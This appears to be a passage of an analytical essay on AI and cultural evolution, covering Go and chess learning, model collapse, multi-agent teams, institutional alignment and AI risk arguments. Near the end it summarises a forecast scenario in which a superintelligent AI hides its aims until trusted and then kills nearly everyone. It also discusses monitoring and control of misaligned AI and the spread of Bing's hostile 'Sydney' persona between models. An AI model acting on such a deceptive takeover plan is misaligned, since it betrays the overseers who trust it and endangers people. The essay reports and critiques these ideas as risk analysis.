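This depends on learners finding the right person to copy. Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) tested that in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, in which 3,450 people learned to sort numbers over 12 generations. Populations preserved rare, excellent methods when people could choose whom to learn from. The experiment involved no machines, so it supports choosing whom to learn from as a general reason for the different outcomes.

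Brinkmann and colleagues propose that a machine's discovery will last if it is hard for people to make, easy enough for them to learn, and visibly better than what they already do. In pilot studies, people discovered simple strategies unaided and couldn't pass on those that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The researchers then chose a task between these extremes. The experiment therefore shows that people can keep a machine's discovery, but not how many real discoveries they could keep. The Riemann proof was hard to find and is plainly valuable, but so far people haven't been able to learn it.

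### Go and chess after the machines

Go players have been learning from superhuman programs for about ten years. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) analysed 5.8 million moves by professionals between 1950 and 2021, comparing each with the move a strong program would have played. Human play improved very little from 1950 to 2016, and then improved suddenly. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these new moves became more strongly associated with good play.

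A natural experiment makes it less likely that other changes in the game caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes South Korean professionals who were serving in the army, without access to a strong program, when it became freely available. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did.

According to *Machine culture*, Go players began to play moves unlike both earlier human moves and AlphaGo's new ones. Copying AlphaGo therefore doesn't explain all of the change in human play. These moves are some of the best evidence that people can build on a machine's discoveries, as they build on one another's.

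Over a longer period, the effect looks smaller. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (Beheim, 2025) analyzes 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024, mainly their first two moves. The mix of openings changed sharply in 2018 but was soon changing no faster than before AlphaGo. No new family of openings appeared, whereas Japanese players in the 1930s had invented many. The findings are compatible, because players can improve a great deal within familiar openings.

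Beheim also points out that later programs learned Go without any human games and still came to favour many of the openings that people use. AlphaZero did the same in chess. This suggests that players had found good openings over the centuries and had less to learn about them from a machine that started from nothing. It is also a reason to expect machine discoveries to be less "alien", at least where people have already searched hard.

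In chess, researchers have deliberately tried to extract a machine's knowledge. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked inside AlphaZero for concepts that human games seemed to lack, and kept those they could teach to another AI. They then showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated the concepts, along with AlphaZero's moves. All four became better at solving such positions. The sample was small, and some of the gain may have come from practice. The study also tested only elite players, so it is weak evidence about what an ordinary player could learn or pass on.

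### What changes in the retelling

Machines also change what they pass on. In 2023 Alberto Acerbi and Joseph Stubbersfield ran transmission chains in which ChatGPT summarised a story, then summarised its own summary, and so on. They used stories that other researchers had already tested on people. ChatGPT tended to keep the same kinds of detail as people do, such as threats, bad news, gossip and anything that fitted a gender stereotype.

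The study tested only one model, which is now old. But if other models have similar biases, their effect could be larger than any one person's. A chatbot that summarises the news for millions of readers has the same biases each time, whereas people who retell a story have somewhat different biases, which may partly cancel out.

There is also evidence that chatbots affect how people talk. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues analysed about 360,000 academic talks on YouTube and 770,000 podcast episodes. Words that ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as "delve" and "meticulous", abruptly became more common after its release. Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT had edited, though that is less likely in a podcast conversation. ChatGPT made existing words more common, which is a change in selection more than in variation.

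### Better stories that are more alike

In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked nearly 300 people to write eight-sentence stories. Some writers could ask GPT-4 for up to five ideas, and readers rated their stories about 8% more novel than those by people who wrote alone. The least creative writers benefited most. But stories by writers who had access to AI ideas were about a tenth more similar to one another. Each writer had a reason to use the AI, even though its use made the collection less varied.

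All of these writers got their ideas from one model, but work by Liwei Jiang and colleagues in 2025 suggests that a choice of models may not restore much variety. They asked 25 models, 50 times each, for a metaphor about time, and most of the answers compared time to either a river or a weaver. The same year, Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found that AI writing suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans.

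Repetition can make this worse. Arend Hintze and colleagues connected a program that draws pictures to one that describes them, and let each work from the other's output. The pictures drifted towards about a dozen stock scenes, such as lighthouses in storms, whatever the starting description. No person intervened, so the experiment shows what the programs tend to do on their own, not what artists do with them. Hao and colleagues' finding that the range of scientific topics narrowed as AI use spread is more worrying, because it concerns real work.

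Cumulative culture depends on variety, because people can only recombine ideas that somebody still has. A billion people who consult a few similar chatbots may stop exploring too soon, as the fully connected groups did in Derex and Boyd's medicine experiment.

Go is an exception. Beheim found that openings were least varied in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee. By then, the internet had merged many small communities of players into a few large ones. Variety rose moderately after superhuman programs arrived. A likely reason is that a program that learns by playing can introduce moves people had neglected, while a language model trained to predict text tends to reproduce what many people have already written.

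### When models learn from models

As more of the text on the web comes from AI, models increasingly learn from other models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested an extreme case. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, trained another copy on the text it produced, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval architecture by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Researchers call this degradation model collapse.

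Rare things are lost first. Suppose a word appears in 1% of sentences, and each generation learns from 100 sentences written by the previous one. The chance that the word appears in none of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, no later generation can learn it. Henrich explained the loss of skills in Tasmania in a similar way.

The experiment mostly replaced the old data with new output in each generation, which developers have little reason to do. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues showed in 2024 how much this matters. In a simple statistical model that they could solve exactly, let e be the error of the first generation. After n generations the error is:

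- n × e, if each generation learns only from the previous one's output
- at most e × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), if each generation also keeps all the earlier data

The first quantity grows without limit, while the second never exceeds about 1.65e. Experiments with language models showed a similar pattern. Developers can also discard bad output before training on it, for example by using a program such as Lean to check proofs.

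So model collapse gives little reason to expect AI progress to stop, but it does give some reason to worry about losing rare knowledge. A language with few written texts could lose some of its vocabulary if chatbots produce most of the new text in it, even while the same models keep improving at English and mathematics.

### Conventions that nobody chose

Groups of models can also develop conventions. In 2025 Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language models play a naming game. The software repeatedly paired two models at random, and each picked a letter from a list. Both gained points if their letters matched and lost points if they didn't. Each model had access only to its own last few games, and its instructions didn't mention a larger group. Even so, groups of 24 or more settled on a single letter.

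The groups settled on some letters more often than others, even when the models had shown no preference for them in their first choices. The preference arose from how the models reacted to earlier successes and failures, so testing each model alone before it played could have missed it. The researchers also added models that always chose a different letter, and once this minority was large enough, the rest of the group switched.

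This is cultural transmission among machines, but it isn't cumulative. One letter is as good as another, so the groups agreed on one without improving anything. The players in each group were also copies of the same model, which probably made agreement easier.

### Participant or channel

The Max Planck Institute's press release on the 2026 experiment, *How AI can contribute to human cultural evolution*, concludes that humans and machines now share a single process of cultural evolution, in which each builds on what the other discovers. The experiment tested only half of this claim, because people learned from the machines, but the machines had trained alone and learned nothing from the people.

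A full participant in cumulative culture would learn from others, improve on what it learned and pass on the improvement. AlphaGo Zero improved on human play without learning from people, and people then learned from it. Language models learn from people and pass on what they know, but in most of the studies of stories and speech they transmitted existing material, favouring some of it over the rest. The 3-SAT algorithm comes closest to meeting all three conditions, because a model learned from human mathematics and added to it, and mathematicians can now read and develop the result. For now, machines participate fully in a few fields where they can check their ideas, while elsewhere they mainly transmit existing culture.

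Researchers could test this more directly by giving the same long task to groups of people, groups of machines and mixed groups in which everyone can learn from everyone else, then tracing the history of each group's best solutions. The machines would be participants if the mixed groups did best and their best solutions had passed back and forth between people and machines, with each adding something. If people did just as well with a good search engine in place of the machines, the machines would be acting as a channel. Most existing chains are too short for this test. Those in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, for example, consist of a draft and two revisions.

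Neither answer would limit AI's power much. A channel that a billion people use can change what they believe, and the company that runs it can adjust what it favours.

How much people can learn from machines matters more for the balance between them. Players who learn a program's strategy become more capable and can keep using that strategy without the program, while players who can't learn it depend on the machine. Brinkmann and colleagues cite the example of AlphaFold, which has not yet given biologists new intuitions about proteins. They also warn that AI systems trained on one another's output may pass on useful strategies that people can't follow, so that human and machine cultures separate.

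## Intelligence from groups of AI agents, from 2025

François Chollet and Ted Chiang used the collective account of intelligence as an objection to predictions of rapid AI progress. They argued that improvement comes from civilisation, so a single AI can't achieve it alone. The objection has less force against many AIs working together, and by 2026 some supporters of the collective account were using it to describe how an intelligence explosion could happen.

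One of them, the sociologist James Evans, co-wrote the 2025 *Science* article that compared large models to markets and libraries and warned against treating them as intelligent agents. A year later, he and his colleagues wrote about billions of agents and concluded that the intelligence explosion "is already here".

In Evans and colleagues' account, each earlier leap in intelligence created a new social unit. Primates formed larger groups. Language let people build on existing knowledge without having to work it out again. Writing, law and bureaucracy produced institutions that could plan further ahead than any of their members. Evans and colleagues expect the next unit to be a mixture of people and AI agents, which they call a centaur. One person might direct many agents, for example, or one AI might serve many people. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part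 of the problem and combine the results. A copy whose part was still too hard could do the same.

This history of past leaps in intelligence fits writing and bureaucracy better than it fits the split between humans and other apes, because human brains also grew much larger after that split. It also leaves open how fast the next leap would be. Evans and colleagues compare the growth of intelligence to that of a city, which usually takes decades, but a developer can start a thousand copies of an agent in minutes. How fast such a group improves depends on what each extra copy adds.

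### An argument inside one model

Evans and colleagues say that a reasoning model already contains a small society. Their evidence comes from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026), which Evans co-wrote. The study compared models that reason at length, such as DeepSeek-R1, with similar models that don't, on 8,262 problems. It used another language model to count four conversational behaviours in the reasoning: answering one's own question, changing perspective, disagreeing with an earlier statement, and reconciling conflicting views. After adjustment for length, DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 35 percentage points more likely than that of its counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, to contain questions and answers, and 21 points more likely to contain a change of perspective.

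To test whether these behaviours cause better answers, Kim and colleagues altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a feature in the model that was active on words such as "Oh!", which mark surprise in conversation. They strengthened this feature while the model played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, 25, 30, 3 and 4 can make 32 as (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The model's accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the feature the other way, accuracy fell to 23.8%.

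They also trained small models by rewarding correct, properly formatted answers. The models began to question themselves more, although the training did not reward this. Models first trained on example dialogues learned faster during this stage than models first trained on monologues about the same problems. After 40 training steps, one model scored about 38% when first trained on dialogues and 28% when first trained on monologues. A version first trained on neither eventually caught up with the dialogue version.

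Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure "causally accounts for" the models' advantage on hard problems. This claim is too strong, because the intervention involved one small model and one arithmetic game, while the comparison of large models was correlational. Besides making the text more conversational, strengthening the surprise feature made the model check its result against the target about six more times per problem. Strengthening a randomly chosen conversational feature helped only about four percentage points more than strengthening a non-conversational one. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from checking, which a person can do without imagining anyone else.

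Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the reasoning is a discussion among simulated people or one mind's simulation of a discussion. For predicting what a model can do, it matters more that the voices in its reasoning all depend on the same parameters, whereas the members of a real society know different things. An exchange between these voices can expose a slip in arithmetic, but it is much less likely to expose a false claim that the model learned in training.

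### What makes a human group intelligent

Evans and colleagues also rely on research about human groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this pattern with a single statistical factor, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor in groups. They gave 192 groups of two to five people (699 people in total) tasks such as solving visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating over limited resources.

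One factor explained 43% to 44% of the variation in the groups' scores, about as much as general intelligence usually explains in individuals. The factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of a group's members (0.15) and the intelligence of its smartest member (0.19). Groups scored higher when their members took turns speaking more equally and were better at judging emotions from pictures of people's eyes.

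Crede and Howardson (2017) disputed the finding in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, arguing that there was not yet enough evidence for a general factor. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) describes a later analysis in which Woolley's collaborators combined 22 of their own studies and again found a factor, which explained 44% of the variation. The analysis left out studies by other teams, most of which conflict with its result. In one of those, by Bates and Gupta, members' average IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found two factors instead of one, but they tested only 29 groups.

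An earlier review, *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021), covered 857 groups and found a correlation of 0.26 between the collective factor and performance on other group tasks. So a group's score on one set of tasks helps predict its performance on others, but researchers haven't established that its members' ability matters little.

The evidence on machines is similar. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) tested teams built on eight language models in 25 wildfire tasks. Better organisation helped across the models, and medium-sized models did better than large ones. The choice of model still made a significant difference.

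### When a team beats one agent

A team of agents usually does more computing than one agent, so it can win simply by spending more. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, gave single agents and teams equal budgets in 260 combinations of model, task and team design. These are their results for five of the six kinds of task, as changes relative to a single agent's score:

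| Task | Best team design | Worst team design |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing company finances | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | +9% | −35% |
| Office work | +6% | −11% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Making objects in the game Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In the finance tasks, a single agent searched news and company filings one after another, while a team could search them at the same time. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent did necessary work, and the messages between agents used up the budget.

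Adding agents also tended to make results worse when one agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The threshold may differ for current models, since the study used models from 2025. The study also reports that agents working without a coordinator amplified errors 17-fold, but this figure estimates the extra work that coordination failures caused. The share of tasks that teams failed rose much less, by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

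In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), teams of software agents were most efficient with about eight members. In larger teams, each agent used more tokens (the units of text a model processes).

In *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, He, Cai and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, comparing a team of agents with a majority vote among as many separate agents as could run on the same number of tokens. When every agent had the whole question, none of three earlier methods of teamwork, including debate, beat the vote on any of six benchmarks.

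The result changed when He and colleagues gave each of four agents some of the decisive facts, while the facts they all shared pointed to a wrong answer. Teams whose members passed on their private facts were right 96% of the time. When agents with the same budget worked separately, at least one was right only 65% of the time, so no method of choosing among their answers could have matched the team. Teams that posted messages on a common board scored 37%. Agents in such discussions tended to pass on conclusions they had drawn from partial information, and others adopted those conclusions without getting the facts.

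Evans and colleagues call conflict between agents a resource, but these experiments suggest that it is useful mainly when the agents know different things. Putting many agents in one place isn't enough either. Evans and colleagues describe Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, as an early glimpse of a society of agents. *Superminds Test* (2026) posted problems there and found that the agents' joint accuracy was 0.14%, about a hundredth of what one model achieved alone. The agents failed mostly because they didn't reply to the posts, 98.4% of which got no comments. This result shows that Moltbook was not organised to solve problems, but it is little evidence of what the same agents could do in a well-run team.

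### A thousand copies of one model

In Henrich's model of craftsmen, a larger population progresses faster because its members' attempts vary. Attempts by copies of one AI model may vary much less. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this with questions people can only estimate answers to, such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago. They collected 2.5 million answers from 15 fairly small models. If a model's errors were independent and unbiased, averaging many of its answers would cancel most of the error. But when one copy greatly overestimated a quantity, the others usually did too.

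A standard formula gives the number of independent answers that N answers are worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the proportion of the variation in errors across all the questions that the answers have in common. For copies of one model, ρ was about 0.91, so 30 copies were equivalent to about 1.1 independent answers. Averaging their answers reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. Without the shared error, averaging would have reduced it by 74% to 79%. Debate made the copies agree but left the shared error almost unchanged.

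Henrich's craftsmen copy the best attempt instead of averaging, which makes numbers more useful. The best of N learners is on average β × ln N above the mean, where β is the spread of their results. If copies share a proportion ρ of the variation, only the rest distinguishes them, and β shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). The best of N copies is then as good as the best of N^√(1−ρ) independent learners. A rough calculation with Fortuna and Bertalanič's values of ρ (0.906 for copies of one model and 0.591 for different models) gives:

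| Group | Worth when the group averages its answers | Worth when it keeps the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 copies of one model | 1.1 independent agents | 8 independent agents |
| 1,000 different models | 1.7 independent agents | 83 independent agents |

These numbers are only illustrative because they come from applying errors on quiz questions to a model of craft skill, and agents that work on a long project may become more different from each other than copies that answer one question. The calculation also covers only repeated attempts at the same problem. A thousand copies that each do a different piece of routine work can still do about a thousand times as much as one copy.

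Using better models may not make their errors less correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one set of tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, and that more accurate models tended to agree more in their errors.

Keeping the best attempt also requires a way to recognise it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote chose the right answer on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker such as Lean can identify a correct attempt.

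### How to restore variety

In Fortuna and Bertalanič's tests, making a model's output more random changed a team's error by about 1% at most. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced error by 6.6% compared with teams of copies, but no mixture beat the most accurate model. Different models have learned from much of the same text, which may be why they often make the same mistakes. Variety can also mean more kinds of mistakes, and *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that only variety among correct lines of reasoning reliably helped.

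Giving the copies different work is more promising. In early 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, had 16 Claude agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. The agents made good progress while there were many separate faults to fix. But when they tried to compile Linux, a very large program, every agent hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, according to Anthropic. InfoQ (2026) reports that Carlini solved this by having each agent compile most of Linux with GCC, a trusted existing compiler, and the remaining files with the new one. Different agents then met different bugs, so the copies no longer all had the same evidence.

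Agents could also get different evidence by running different experiments or working with different people. This is a good argument for the mixed groups of people and agents that Evans and colleagues expect, since people know many things that are not in any model's training data. Keeping some agents apart for a while might help too, as it did for the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's medicine experiment.

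A group can then use what it finds to train its successors. He and colleagues had four copies of a small model solve planning puzzles together, and trained the next generation on the plans that a simulator accepted. Over four generations, the group's accuracy rose from 61% to 95%. This is a small example of AIs improving as a group without human teachers or labelled answers. The gains on new puzzles shrank quickly, from 30 percentage points in the first round to 8 in the second and 2 in the third, partly because little was left to improve. The group could also check its plans reliably with the simulator, and most research lacks such a check.

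### Roles, rules and checks

If powerful AI is a society, making each agent safe may not make the society safe. The most familiar way to align a language model is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers that people prefer. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, and say that it can't scale to billions of agents. They propose "institutional alignment", which controls agents through roles, rules and checks like those of human institutions. In their example, a courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, an attorney and a jury must do, whoever fills the roles. Governments would use AI systems to check others. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine an executive-branch AI's risk assessments.

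The objection to human feedback is partly mistaken. The number of copies is not itself a problem, because a developer trains a model once and every copy inherits the result. But this training mostly covers how a model answers a person, and groups of models can behave in ways that don't appear when models are tested alone. In Ashery and colleagues' naming game, groups came to favour particular letters even when the individual models had shown no preference. Rules for the whole group could address such effects.

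The courtroom comparison leaves out shared errors. A judge can correct an attorney partly because they have different information and interests. If the hiring algorithm and its auditor are copies of one model, the auditor may miss the bias it is supposed to find. Effective checks would probably need models with different training, access to different evidence, and people who can investigate independently.

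Human institutions also rely on sanctions. A judge who takes bribes can lose her job and go to prison, and that risk deters other judges. Evans and colleagues don't explain what would make an agent keep to its role when breaking the rules would serve its goal better. Until someone explains this, institutional alignment looks more like an addition to training individual models well than a replacement for it.

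## What follows for AI power and for arguments about risk

Institutional alignment is meant for a world full of powerful AI agents. Many people who see intelligence as collective doubt that AI will be that powerful soon, though they doubt different parts of the risk argument. The argument is that AI systems will exceed people in general problem-solving, greater ability brings greater power, the advance may be fast, and the systems may pursue goals that don't match ours, so people may lose control of their future.

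The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a widely discussed version of these doubts in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They class AI as a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades, and they think people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

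### People with their tools

Step 1 depends on whom an AI has to outperform. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that biology doesn't fix human ability, because human intelligence is special for its mastery of tools, including AI. A better AI can therefore also improve the people it is compared with. They predict that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events, especially if those people work in teams with simple software. They argue that forecasting, unlike chess, depends mostly on data and training rather than enormous amounts of calculation, so a good team may already be close to the best possible accuracy. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

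The blogger Scott Alexander replied that evolution on the African savannah had not selected people for accurate forecasting, so there was no reason to think they were near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they had never meant people without tools. Their prediction about trained teams is useful because it could turn out to be false. Their broader point, that people can use AI too, is reassuring only while people's own contribution still improves the result. Someone who repeats a chess program's moves plays as well as the program but contributes nothing.

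Alexander had a related argument with Steven Pinker in autumn 2026. *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (Alexander, 2026) quotes Pinker's view that any intelligent system is good at some problems and not others, and is limited by the need for knowledge that it can get only through observation and experiment. Alexander answered that each generation of GPT models has been more capable than the last, and that nobody has a good reason to expect improvement to stop just below the human level. He added that the best models at translation also tend to be the best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events, often without special training in those skills.

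That is fairly good evidence against the idea that each ability has to be built separately, but it doesn't answer Pinker's point about observation. The need to observe limits an isolated thinker more than a widely used system, whose users tell it what they have seen and try out its suggestions. An AI also doesn't have to know everything to outperform people, so Pinker's point leaves step 1 mostly intact.

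### More code than software

The objection to step 2 is stronger. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a more capable model is only the first stage. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, a company creates a better language model, someone uses it to build a legal research tool, and someone then has to convince law firms to adopt it. Tests of the model reveal little about the later stages. Narayanan notes in a set of slides that an AI can pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend all day answering exam questions.

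In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. This happened even though programming should be one of the easiest places to turn ability into results. At the upper figure, coding rose to 2.8 times its earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, so each release took more than twice as much coding as before.

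Some of the extra code may have made releases larger or better, which wouldn't show up in a count of releases. But much better software would probably have attracted more downloads. A more likely explanation is that people still have to decide what to build, test it and find users, and AI has sped up this work much less than it has sped up coding.

How far this finding extends depends on whether an AI's operator needs other people to cooperate. An independent developer needs strangers to download her app. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't need customers for the code, and neither does a criminal who uses AI to break into a bank. Step 2 is therefore stronger where the operator can use the output directly than where the operator needs many people to change what they do.

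A more general reply is that if power comes from inherited knowledge, large numbers, shared learning and institutions, AI systems already have access to all four. They learn from humanity's writing, run in many copies that can share what they learn, and work inside companies and governments. A lone AI without any of this would be weak, but developers have little reason to build one. The main things AI systems lack are property, legal standing and hands, which the people who use them can supply.

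*AI 2027*, a forecast that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, includes a scenario of this kind. In Pinker's summary (*Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, 2026), a superintelligent AI waits until people think they have solved alignment. It helps to cure most diseases and end poverty, covers prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, and only then kills nearly everyone. The scenario isn't evidence that this will happen, but the collective account doesn't rule it out. People trust the AI and let it build an industrial base first, so it doesn't have to defeat civilisation from outside by being clever.

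### Slow adoption and fast laboratories

On step 3, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which requires people to use it and change how they work. Their guide reports that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day almost a year after their release. In one survey of American doctors, about 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Henry Farrell adds in *Understanding AI as a social technology* that new technologies spread slowly because they often require deep social changes, and people fight over which changes to make and who should benefit.

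The ChatGPT figure also supports the opposite conclusion. According to the guide, use of the thinking models rose dramatically once GPT-5 began choosing automatically when to use them. Before that, users had to select the model themselves, and one company removed that obstacle for everybody at once. No company can remove a law, a professional habit or an old radar system that way. Adoption will therefore probably stay slow in hospitals and control towers but could be very quick wherever a software update is enough.

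Recursive self-improvement is a harder case for their view. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that it will not produce superintelligence, because the main obstacles to building and using powerful AI lie outside the AI and a better design can't remove them. They also acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that recursive self-improvement would make this more likely. Narayanan (2026) makes a similar exception in *What will be left for us to work on?*, saying that the framework holds unless something like self-improvement causes a sudden break. METR's later estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before makes this exception more important.

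Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, restate the position. They call advanced AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and plan to measure AI's progress towards self-improvement. They still think that people and organisations will change more slowly than the technology and so will set the pace of its effects. In their example from medicine, people who expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon tend to forget that clinical trials take years, and those who point this out often stop there instead of asking how to make trials faster.

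Like METR, they see a gap between AI performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they think it is growing. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers.

The restatement is easier to defend than the original essay, partly because it contains more concessions. If institutions are the main obstacle, people can reform them, and competing companies and governments have strong reasons to try. Slow adoption is good evidence that AI won't transform the whole of society overnight, but weaker evidence about progress inside a laboratory, where the people who build the models are also the first to use them. Richard Ngo's version of the risk argument doesn't depend on rapid change.

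### Controlling an AI whose goals differ from ours

Narayanan and Kapoor also answer step 4. They think people can control an AI even if its goals don't match theirs, and that this doesn't look especially hard. The methods in *AI as Normal Technology* include audits, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system access only to what it needs, and they expect such control to make up a growing share of people's jobs. In their guide, they note that this argument is largely separate from the one about slow adoption, so someone can accept either without the other.

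The methods use an AI's dependence on its tools, but they also require people who understand the work well enough to notice when something is wrong. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, argues that reliable models could erode this understanding, because people who can easily get correct answers have less reason to learn why they are correct. The argument is philosophical, and Hila doesn't measure how much understanding people lose, but a supervisor who needs one AI to explain another AI's work can't check either of them well.

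### Systems that serve people because they need them

The accounts discussed so far mostly ask how an AI could gain power over human institutions. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, start from the institutions instead and ask why they serve people in the first place. Their argument has six parts:

1. Economies, states and cultures roughly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees this.
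2. People keep these systems useful partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue that reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble spreads between systems. For example, a company can use its profits to influence the laws that govern it.
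6. In the end, people may be unable to command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

In the economy, the mechanism works through wages. About 60% of American national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. A café sells coffee to an office worker because she has money, and she has money mainly because an employer needs her. If AI does her job more cheaply and nobody replaces her income, the café loses a customer. Businesses then have more reason to sell to those who now have the money, such as companies that need electricity for their AI systems.

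Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a mild form of this outcome from a severe one. In the mild form, people stay comfortable, through welfare payments or shares in companies, but have less and less say in what the economy produces. In the severe form, AI systems outbid them for land and energy, and people can't afford necessities even though total output is growing. In a simple model in the paper, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before machines can do everything, so the period before the collapse could look reassuring.

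States also need people to pay taxes, fight and work as officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this is one reason governments extended education and the vote. A ruler who needs thousands of soldiers has to worry that they will refuse to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons might remove that worry. The paper's closest existing example of a state that depends less on its people is the rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue. Because it needs less tax from its citizens, it has less reason to listen to them.

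The argument about culture is that an idea can do more harm if machines can carry it and pass it on. In the past, a belief that ruined the people who held it tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. The paper's early example is "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with Sydney, journalists wrote about it, and these texts became training data. Later, a model from a different company could adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. This shows that a pattern of behaviour can spread from one model to others, though people did much of the spreading in this case.

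People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. Slow adoption doesn't prevent this, because each firm or ministry can replace its workers one at a time, with a sensible reason each time.

### Whether people would lose their influence

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume AI progress will continue without interruption while people lose power. This assumption needs a defence, because building advanced AI requires chip factories, power stations, investors and political stability. Mass unemployment could bring strikes, a collapse in demand or a government elected to stop the process. But Kulveit's argument would still hold despite some interruptions, as long as AI resumed taking over work after each one.

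Another objection is that dependence explains only part of why states look after people. Pensioners do little paid work, but democracies spend heavily on them, largely because they vote. Norway had a stable democracy before it found oil and has kept it since, so rentier income doesn't always lead a government to ignore its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and army, and that pensioners live among workers whom the state can't ignore. No government has yet been able to do without its population entirely, so history can't settle the question. It does suggest that citizens would keep their influence for longer in countries with strong democratic institutions.

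Much of the argument depends on competition, since a firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. Governments can limit this competition within a country by imposing the same rule on every firm, as they did when they banned child labour. Limiting it between countries is much harder, particularly in military matters.

Some readers would also expect people to find new work, as they did after earlier waves of automation. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions the comparison with the Industrial Revolution. When machines replaced muscles, people turned to work that needed brains, and it isn't clear what they would turn to when machines replaced brains. They might do work in which customers want a human being, such as nursing or live music. That would give them an income, but they would have less leverage over their government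 than if its taxes, army and administration all depended on them.

### General ability from many agents

A second risk argument based on collectives concerns groups of AI agents. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, write that most safety research assumes AGI will arrive as a single system. They want researchers to take seriously the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", that general ability may first appear in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. For example, one agent might be able to search company records, a second to write contracts and a third to make payments. Together they might be able to buy a company, and a safety test of any one of them would not reveal this.

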